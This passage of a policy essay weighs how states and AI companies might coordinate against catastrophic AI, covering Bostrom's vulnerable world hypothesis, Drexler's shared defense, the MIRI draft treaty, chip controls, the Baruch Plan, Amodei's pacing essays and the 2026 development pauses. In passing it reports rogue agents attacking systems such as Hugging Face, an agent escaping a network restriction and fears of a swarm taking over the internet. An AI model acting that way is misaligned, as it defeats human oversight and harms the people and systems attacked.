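The calculation also treats each agent as a separate test of the defenses. Suppose instead there is a 10% chance that the defenses share one flaw that every dangerous agent would find. With ten outsiders, somebody will almost certainly release an agent within ten years, so the risk is about 10%. Persuading five of them to join lowers the risk only to 9%, and with one outsider left it is still 4%. In that case, looking for the shared flaw is a better use of effort than recruiting members.

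### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for near-universal participation in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and no one knows how to put a ball back.

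In his main example, nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make, and anyone can set one off by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Some people would do it even at the cost of their own lives, so cities could not survive for long, however much most people wanted them to.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns or solve serious coordination problems with one another, and people's motives differ widely.

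Who has to cooperate depends on the kind of dangerous technology, which Bostrom calls a "black ball". If it lets individuals cause mass destruction, every state needs preventive policing good enough to stop nearly all of them, and some global body has to deal with states that won't provide it. If the danger is that a powerful state would gain by striking first, the states with such weapons have to reach an agreement, and policing individuals adds little. To show how far policing might have to go, Bostrom describes a world in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI passes suspicious recordings to officers. He presents this as an illustration, not a policy he recommends now.

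Critics focus on the remedy, a global police force. It would have no outside rival, so if it became oppressive, people might never be able to remove it. Bostrom accepts that better surveillance and stronger global government carry this risk, but he gives no probability for either oppression or a black ball, so readers can't tell which danger is larger. Critics also argue that nothing could refute the hypothesis. However many harmless technologies people invent, the next one might be a black ball, so the argument could justify any amount of surveillance.

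Supporters of defensive technology object that civilization can also be made harder to destroy, but air filters and DNA synthesis screening would not stop the easily made nuclear bomb that Bostrom imagines.

Who must take part depends on the technology. Training the most capable models in 2026 takes thousands of chips, so only a few companies and governments have to accept limits on training. Screening DNA orders works only if nearly every supplier takes part.

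### Whether a few strong states are enough

Some of Drexler's remarks suggest that he expects a small number of powers to keep the peace. According to a viewer's online account of his 2018 talk, he argued that leaders with advanced AI services would not try to take over the world because they would risk being stopped and punished. Anyone who tried would eventually have to overthrow the Chinese government, for example, which would act against a credible attempt.

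The viewer objected that this works only while the powers are roughly equal. If the United States secretly made an advance in computer hardware that let it run far larger neural networks, no other country would have the hardware to use its software, even if the software leaked. Deterrence would fail just when the United States gained the ability to dominate. The viewer added that even equality might not be enough. If AI advisers told every government that whoever moved first would certainly win, each would have a reason to move first. To stop the first mover, a government might have to dominate the world for a while itself.

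Deterrence works on governments and companies because they have territory, citizens or property to lose. It does much less against a rogue agent with nothing that others can threaten, or against a developer who doesn't expect to lose control of an AI. Strong states might therefore deter one another from attempting conquest, but they would still have to prevent accidents at home and abroad.

A reviewer of Drexler's report made a similar point. The report's model depends on fairly responsible organizations building advanced services well before anyone else can build equally powerful AI. The reviewer found this plausible but considered it one of the weakest parts of the analysis. Drexler suggests in section 40 that existing supercomputers may already match the raw computing power of a human brain. If so, hardware limits would not keep powerful AI in the hands of a few large institutions for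 long.

### Proposed arrangements

The most detailed proposal for a worldwide limit comes from MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary on each article. They argue that a halt has to cover every country. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

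Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list. Anyone with chips equal in computing power to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored building. The draft also restricts research that would make AI more capable in general, with exceptions for specific uses such as self-driving cars. These limits are strict. The training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used roughly four times the 10²⁴ limit.

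The United States and China would start as the only members of an Executive Council, and either could veto a decision. All other states could join, and they would have a reason to: only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Pressure on outsiders would begin with export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If a state or company kept working toward superintelligence, members could disrupt that work.

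Scher and colleagues compare their draft with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which has 191 members. Four states still acquired nuclear weapons outside it. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and North Korea left. That is a good record for nuclear weapons, because a state can own them for decades without using them. But the draft is based on the assumption that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, in which case even one exception would be too many.

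The draft conflicts with Drexler's proposal because a ban on large training runs would also keep defenders from building the superintelligent-level services they need. Scher and colleagues reject defense as a substitute for the ban. They expect at least one new technology to be catastrophically dangerous and too hard to defend against, and they think that even where defense eventually wins, AI will for a time be able to attack systems that nobody has yet secured. The backlog of unrepaired software flaws in 2026 supports their worry about that period. They argue that at least one attack will get through, but at least one secret project may also evade the ban. They admit that leaders may one day have to weigh that risk against abandoning the agreement.

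Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, proposed a smaller arrangement in his 2023 essay *AI and Catastrophic Risk*. Governments would fund a network of secure, nonprofit laboratories in several countries, under joint oversight, to study safe AI and prepare countermeasures against rogue AI. With several laboratories, no single failure or takeover could ruin the project. The network could begin with a handful of democracies. It would raise the share of agents that defenders stop but would not reduce the number of developers outside the network, so it moves the world to the right in the table above but not down. Moving the world down as well would require additional rules on who may train or run the most capable models.

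A third approach relies on the chip supply chain. A few companies, mostly in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, make the most advanced chips or the equipment and memory those chips need. The governments of these countries can therefore limit everyone else's access without their agreement. Leicht points out that a government controlling both chips and the best software could also use AI to monitor and restrict other people's access to AI, which would make its control hard to escape.

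American export controls are an example of this approach and its weaknesses. Chinese companies could use advanced chips by renting time on them in data centers in other countries. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop this, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. President Trump also suggested that week that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Controls that depend on one government's trade policy can change whenever that policy does, and the countries they exclude have a strong motive to build their own chips.

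| Arrangement | Who has to join | What it limits | How members enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | The United States and China first, then nearly all states | Training, chip clusters and AI research | Inspections, sanctions, disruption of forbidden projects | One hidden project or a quarrel between the two leaders |
| Bengio's network | A group of willing governments | Little by itself | Joint oversight of the laboratories | Outsiders keep building |
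| Chip controls | States that make chips and the equipment for them | Access to computing power | Export licenses, penalties for companies | Smuggling, remote access, rival chipmakers |

Giving only the United States and China a veto makes decisions possible, but every other state has to accept rules that those two can change without its consent. If the two disagree, the council can't adopt anything new. In an emergency, the technical body's director could tighten a threshold alone, but only for 30 days.

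In talks open to every country, the states whose participation matters most can also be the ones most able to prevent an agreement. In November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two more years discussing a possible accord on weapons that select and attack targets without human control, but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Most countries supported work toward a treaty, and activists blamed military powers, including Russia and the United States, for blocking stronger language.

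### Why the number keeps growing

The MIRI draft assumes that dangerous training needs many chips. Sixteen H100 chips running without interruption would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so leaving a cluster of that size unmonitored seems safe only until algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 3.7 × 10²², and the same chips could train it in 27 days. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. Without the limits on research, Scher and colleagues expect consumer computers to become dangerous eventually, and they don't think anyone should monitor those.

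Falling costs add developers as well as sites. If a dangerous model costs $1 billion to train and the cost falls by two thirds each year, it will cost about $37 million after three years. If ten organizations outside an agreement can afford it at first, and that number grows in proportion to the fall in cost, 270 will be able to afford it by then. To keep the yearly risk constant, defenders would have to cut their failure rate by two thirds every year, for example from 10% to about 0.4% after three years.

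Publishing a model can also suddenly increase the number of parties that must take part. While a few companies hold the parameters of a dangerous model, an agreement only has to bind those companies and protect their computers from theft. Once one of them publishes the parameters, anyone with enough hardware to run the model becomes a possible source of a rogue agent, and running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Leicht expects the dangers of today's leading systems to reach consumer hardware this way eventually if governments don't intervene.

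An agreement on what companies may publish therefore needs far fewer members than an agreement on what people do with a published model. It also has to come first, and open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, which leaves little time. Scher and colleagues similarly argue for stopping before anyone trains a dangerous system, because governments would otherwise have to control how people run models, which would require much more intrusive measures.

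An agreement of this kind has to include China. Leicht notes that most of the leading open models are Chinese, and that Chinese developers release most of their leading models openly. American companies that publish their models would have to accept the same rule, or China would have little reason to accept it.

### Cooperation in December 2026

The United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, but neither had accepted a limit on developing it. In September 2026, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and said they would meet again by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", "super intelligence" being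 the Trump administration's new name for AI in general, and China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Experts expected less. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who thought the September summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

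Even a modest incident channel could help identify whose agents are behind an attack, which took two cooperating companies a week after the attack on Hugging Face in July. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant using the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on cases of grave physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That threshold would probably have excluded the July attack, even though it was a valuable warning.

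Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. In China's account, Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI that always remains under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and moderate regulation.

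The United States and China kept competing throughout. The new chip restrictions came three days before the meeting, and China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed them. The Epoch Times reported that Bessent told CNBC the United States "must stay ahead" and that AI-based attacks came from Chinese models (Frudd, 2026). However, the summer's best-documented attack came from an American company. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of AI, which seems to rule out anything like the MIRI draft while he is president. The opposition Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. One of their representatives, Yassamin Ansari, called for a ban on artificial superintelligence, but she does not speak for her whole party.

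The main measure inside the United States was voluntary. On September 29, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). On December 3, the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month. They also promised minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and said they would aim to have independent board committees review compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

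These dates make the accord easier to check than most voluntary promises. But the accord names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions, as James Görgen notes in his opinion essay *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (2026). A company that missed a deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps pressure from the White House. The administration was considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The accord covered no Chinese developer, and no American one beyond the six.

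Some jurisdictions have binding laws. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that offer the largest general-purpose models in Europe to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the amount at which the MIRI draft would ban training altogether. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Since 2023, China has required companies to assess the security of many public AI services and register them, although its rules deal largely with the content those services show users.

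The United States had no comparable federal law. Leicht's preferred bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give outside evaluators a formal role in checking frontier models, but it was still a proposal. Congress had passed neither of Senator Mark Kelly's two bills on human responsibility for military AI. Until Congress or the White House requires AI companies to report incidents, American officials on the new channel to Beijing will know mainly what the companies choose to tell them.

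## Using a temporary lead to build an international security system

Two wary governments negotiating as equals may agree to little more than an incident channel. A country with a clear lead in AI has more to bargain with. It could use the lead to dominate its rivals, or it could slow down to make its own AI safer. It could also build defenses and offer its rivals a share in them, which comes closest to the impartial protection Drexler wants. The nearest precedent for such an offer concerns nuclear weapons.

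### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity and inspect and license the rest. Once this system worked, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and give the authority its technical knowledge.

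Most of the plan came from a report that Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had prepared for the State Department that March. They wanted to spread the authority's plants among many countries. A state that seized the plants on its territory would reveal its intentions and would still need perhaps a year to make a bomb. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and ruled out using the Security Council veto to protect them.

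Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, and the veto would remain.

The Soviet Union had understandable reasons to refuse the American plan. It would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own bomb program while the United States still had bombs and knew how to make more. Most members of the United Nations then sided with the United States, so without its veto the Soviet Union could expect to lose any vote on punishment. Stalin had also begun a crash program in August 1945, helped by spies in the American program, and did not intend to stay behind. The United States weakened its case by testing two bombs in the Pacific weeks after making the offer.

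The commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. By the time the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, the American stockpile had grown from about nine to about 170. Many historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted foreign inspectors on any terms, so a better offer might also have failed.

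As with the Baruch Plan, somebody would have to give up an advantage first, and the weaker side would have to trust whoever controls the authority. In other ways AI is harder. The United States made its offer with a little over three years of its monopoly left, whereas leads in AI last months. Uranium plants are large and hard to move, but anyone who steals a model's parameters can copy them. Drexler's idea has one advantage over Baruch's: a working shared defense would protect a state even if its rival cheated. There was no defense against atomic bombs, so a state that disarmed while its rival cheated would have been helpless.

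### How Amodei's view of a lead changed

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a different bargain in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called it an "entente strategy", the title of a forthcoming RAND paper he cited. A coalition of democracies would seek an advantage in AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply of chips, expanding its AI quickly and delaying its adversaries' access to chips. It would use AI to achieve military superiority, and would offer AI's benefits to a growing group of countries that supported it, until even its worst adversaries were better off giving up the competition.

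This repeats the sequence that the Soviet Union rejected, in which the weaker side stops competing while the stronger side keeps its weapons. Amodei also hoped that the coalition might turn a temporary advantage into a durable one, which a rival would probably see as a plan never to share power. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, objected that month that nobody would control the AI, whoever won the race.

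In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei paid more attention to how whoever leads in AI might abuse that power. He argued that only comparably powerful AI could defend against AI-designed drones and cyberattacks, and that the leader's advantage might grow because each generation of AI helps to build the next. He doubted that nuclear deterrence would hold, since AI might find hidden submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. He therefore wanted to deny China chips and chip-making tools, and he thought a coalition with predominant AI could contain autocracies and limit their abuses.

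But he also listed democracies and AI companies among those who might misuse such power. He would bar democratic governments from using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home, and he worried that a handful of people could command a drone army. His five recommendations did not repeat the 2024 offer to share AI's benefits with countries that joined. In the same essay, he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI untenable.

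By September he wanted to slow it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He worried that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet. An extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, if developers spent it on alignment, could in his view greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

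1. AI companies give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies and governments in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress.
3. Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei still wanted to keep the democracies' lead over China "as large as possible" and considered a global pause unlikely, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also backed tighter chip controls and measures against the theft and imitation of American models. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

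The purpose of the lead is mainly what changed. In 2024 he wanted it to provide military superiority to bargain with. By late 2026 he also wanted it to leave room for caution, and he saw rival governments as possible partners in safety even before they accepted the coalition's terms. His three steps do not include a jointly run defense. He does not mention Drexler in his 2026 argument for a democratic coalition or in his account of the three steps. The closest he comes to Drexler's idea is a remark in the November essay that AI is likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that people build carelessly or misuse.

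The plan met resistance from both governments it depends on. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, and that China's *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Bauschard (2026) questions the value of the lead itself in *The Race to What?*, asking how a small advantage in AI models becomes military domination, how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why the United States would still control AI that powerful.

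### Drexler's case against betting on victory

In 2025, Drexler argued more broadly, in essays such as "Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race", that no state can have good reason to be confident of winning such a race. According to *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, nobody knows how algorithms will improve, what rivals have developed in secret, how reliable intelligence reports are, or how a conflict between AI systems would end. He expects these uncertainties to last until it is too late to change course.

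The May 2025 AI Prospects essay *Coercive Cooperation* illustrates the choice with invented payoffs for two states. The first number in each cell is State A's gain or loss.

| | State B seeks shared defense | State B seeks dominance |
|---|---|---|
| State A seeks shared defense | +95, +95 | −100, +100 |
| State A seeks dominance | +100, −100 | ±100 each, outcome unknown |

If A has a chance p of winning the race in the bottom right cell, its expected payoff from racing is 200p − 100. That exceeds 95 only if p is above 97.5%. A state that could count on shared defense should therefore race only if it were almost certain to win.

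But A can't count on B to choose shared defense. If B seeks shared defense, A does slightly better by seizing dominance (100 instead of 95). If B seeks dominance, A does much better by competing for it (0 on average, at even odds) than by seeking shared defense (a loss of 100). Seeking dominance is better for A in both cases, so the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Drexler's claim that rational states would cooperate holds only if they have mutual confidence, a condition he includes.

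Monitoring could provide some of that confidence. Suppose A cheats on a shared defense, and B has a chance q of noticing in time to return both of them to the race. Cheating is then worth 100 × (1 − q), which is less than the 95 from shared defense if q is above 5%, so even weak monitoring would be enough. But Drexler acknowledges that his numbers may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary". If a government valued shared defense at only 60 because it badly wanted to win, q would have to exceed 40%.

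He sets the two gains so close together because he expects AI to expand production enormously. Suppose that total resources grow a thousandfold and that each doubling of a state's resources adds the same amount to its welfare. A state that starts with half of the total and keeps that share gains ln 1,000, or about 6.9 units of welfare. If it took 90% instead, it would gain about 7.5. By fighting for the larger share, the state would risk the whole gain to increase it by less than a tenth.

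Drexler doesn't expect governments to see this soon, because they don't know that strong defense is possible, their armed forces are organized around winning, and each fears that the other will exploit any concession. He proposes "coercive cooperation", in which one state pressures another to accept an arrangement that benefits both. Military competition can continue in the meantime, since the same factories, laboratories and defense contractors could later produce defenses on a vast scale. Some officials in the rival government probably want the same outcome and might support the pressure.

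Drexler would have the leader apply pressure through warnings rather than threats, a distinction he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In a threat, the speaker promises a punishment they would rather not carry out, such as a nuclear strike on behalf of an ally, while in a warning they describe what will follow anyway, such as a country defending itself if invaded. The leader would warn that an unlimited AI race may destroy both countries, which is more believable and less provocative than a threat.

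But a leader in the race can't easily present its dangers as a fact of nature, because the rival will blame the leader for them. Drexler also suggests that a state signals possible hostile intent if it understands that mutual security is feasible and still rejects it, so the other side would naturally respond with military preparations. By that test, the Soviet refusal of 1946 would have been a sign of aggression, although the Soviet Union also had defensive reasons for refusing. Governments would need to ask what a rival objected to before drawing conclusions from its refusal.

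The argument also assumes that strong defense is possible, and the evidence for that is mixed. Drexler writes that advanced AI resources, properly positioned, "can thwart anything". He imagines, for example, AI that monitors gene synthesis everywhere and stops anyone who tries to make a pandemic organism. He admits that intervention on this scale raises dystopian prospects. A rival would also have to accept it on its own territory.

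Others think warnings will not be enough. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. The 2024 entente left out this need to offer the weaker side something better than second place.

### Deterrence by sabotage

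A rival that feels left behind may act before it receives an offer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, argues that states would sabotage any rival that bid for AI dominance. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and in the extreme case bomb data centers. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from the attempt. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the position of the great powers. To keep it stable, they recommend making clear which acts would lead to which responses, and building data centers far from cities.

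Nuclear deterrence works because a country can retaliate after an attack, but sabotage has to succeed before the rival finishes its project, so the saboteur must notice the project in time and know where it is. That is plausible for a training run on 100,000 chips in a known building. It is much less plausible if progress comes from better algorithms that a company tests in ordinary data centers, where a bid for dominance may never become visible. A state may also treat the bombing of its data center as the start of a war.

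This kind of deterrence makes a bid for dominance riskier, which strengthens the case for the leader to offer a shared defense early. But training superintelligent-level security services would look much like training AI for conquest, so rivals might sabotage a project even if it was meant to protect them. Letting rivals watch the work is therefore a concession that also serves as a precaution against sabotage.

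### The leader's choices

A leader who wants to offer a shared defense has to make four decisions, and each option can fail.

| Decision | One option | The alternative |
|---|---|---|
| When to offer | Early, but the rival may expect to catch up and see no need to accept | Late, but the offer looks like an ultimatum and the leader has less reason to share |
| What to share | Finished protection, such as repairs and detectors, but recipients depend on the leader and may suspect hidden openings | AI models and designs, but rivals can use them for weapons |
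| What to verify first | The rival's projects, but this repeats the offer of 1946 | The leader's own projects, but the leader reveals secrets and may get nothing back |
| What to do after a refusal | Continue alone, but this looks like preparation for attack | Punish or sabotage the rival, but this may start a war |

Dividing the bargain into small steps helps with all four decisions. Schelling observed that two parties who can't trust each other with one large exchange can often make a series of small ones, because each risks little at a time. If two states split the bargain into ten equal exchanges, a state that cheats on the first gains at most a tenth of the total and loses the rest. The early steps could cover things that threaten nobody, such as pathogen detectors and repairs to software that both countries use. The two sides could then simultaneously open one data center each to the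 other's inspectors.

But a lead of a few months leaves little time for small steps. New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, built on decades of earlier agreements and still took about a year to negotiate and another ten months to enter into force. An AI treaty would also need approval from two thirds of the US Senate. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the security company Gladstone AI, call a treaty a non-starter for this reason. In *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they told Shapira that they instead expect an AI disaster with many deaths to push Trump and Xi into direct talks. They also said that the technology to verify China's compliance doesn't yet exist.

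Governments can move faster without a treaty. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and asked the Soviet Union to respond. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. There were no inspections, and the United States has since accused Russia of not keeping all its promises. Both men were also cutting weapons they no longer much wanted, which is easier than giving up a lead. The episode is therefore a good model for the first steps of a bargain, but not for the last ones.

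Defenses can alarm a rival even when the leading country offers to share them. In 1986 President Ronald Reagan told Gorbachev that the United States would share its planned shield against nuclear missiles. The Soviet side feared that a country with such a shield could strike first without facing retaliation. Gorbachev replied that he couldn't take the offer seriously when the United States would not even share oil equipment or dairy machinery. The United States would meet the same doubt if it offered to share AI defenses while tightening controls on chips. The offer would be more believable if the defenses were already running in the rival's territory, under the rival's control.

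The leader may also decide to keep its power. Once the defense is finished, nobody can force it to honor a promise to share control. The international authority that Bernard Baruch proposed would have received American bomb-making knowledge only after the controls were in place. To make its promise believable, the leader has to give something up while others can still respond, for instance by letting rivals hold some of the keys needed to operate the security system. This limits the leader's freedom to act against a rogue agent, since a key holder can refuse.

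If the rival refuses the offer, the leader's safest course is to keep building defenses that are useless for conquest, let the rival watch, and leave the offer open. This gives up the chance to force a quick agreement, and it works only if engineers can build such defenses.

### Whether the pauses of 2026 bought time

In 2026, AI companies delayed some of their work and held some models back from the public, and several of their leaders asked for a slower pace. These steps could have given people more time to prepare. OpenAI's pause after its agent escaped a network restriction in September was too short to stop newer models, since AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by December 1.

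Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) and other November 30 reports. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that the company paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to develop more capable ones, though safety work may continue. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company produced a new frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 8%, and a 90-day wait by at most half. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models.

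Competitors did not stop. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a delay by one of them does little to postpone the first dangerous agent. If every developer in the world had waited six weeks while defensive work continued, the defenders' shortfall would have fallen from the earlier estimate of eight to eleven months to about seven to ten.

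Outsiders also can't easily check whether Anthropic delayed anything. Tech Trenches' skeptical *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to resume. Its new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. *Same Song, New Ticker* still accepts that the schedule changed, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Independent evaluators inside the company could settle such questions, but Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* finds that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

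The delay that most clearly helped defenders came earlier. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. For the last couple of months, the partners in Project Glasswing had a tool that attackers lacked, though slow repairs in open-source projects cancelled much of the benefit.

Holding back models may also shrink the American lead less than Amodei's critics fear. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies kept new models private for longer, Chinese developers would have less to copy, so the gap might stay the same or widen. Limits on computing power would shrink the lead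 but probably not eliminate it. With a lead of 13 to 14 months, defenders who needed 15 months would be only one or two months short, provided that all American companies kept to the slower pace.

A shared security system requires openness, but that lead depends on secrecy. A leader that gave a rival its best models for defense would let the rival catch up faster. It could instead keep the models and share what they produce, such as software repairs and designs for detectors and verification equipment, as Anthropic does when it sends customers the results of its scans.

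Who should decide the pace is also unsettled. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to regulate and was preparing to sell shares. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, is more worried about the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

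Anthropic has said it is using its six weeks to protect its model's parameters and improve the model's alignment. Both would make a rogue agent less likely, but neither would produce an offer that a rival government could accept.
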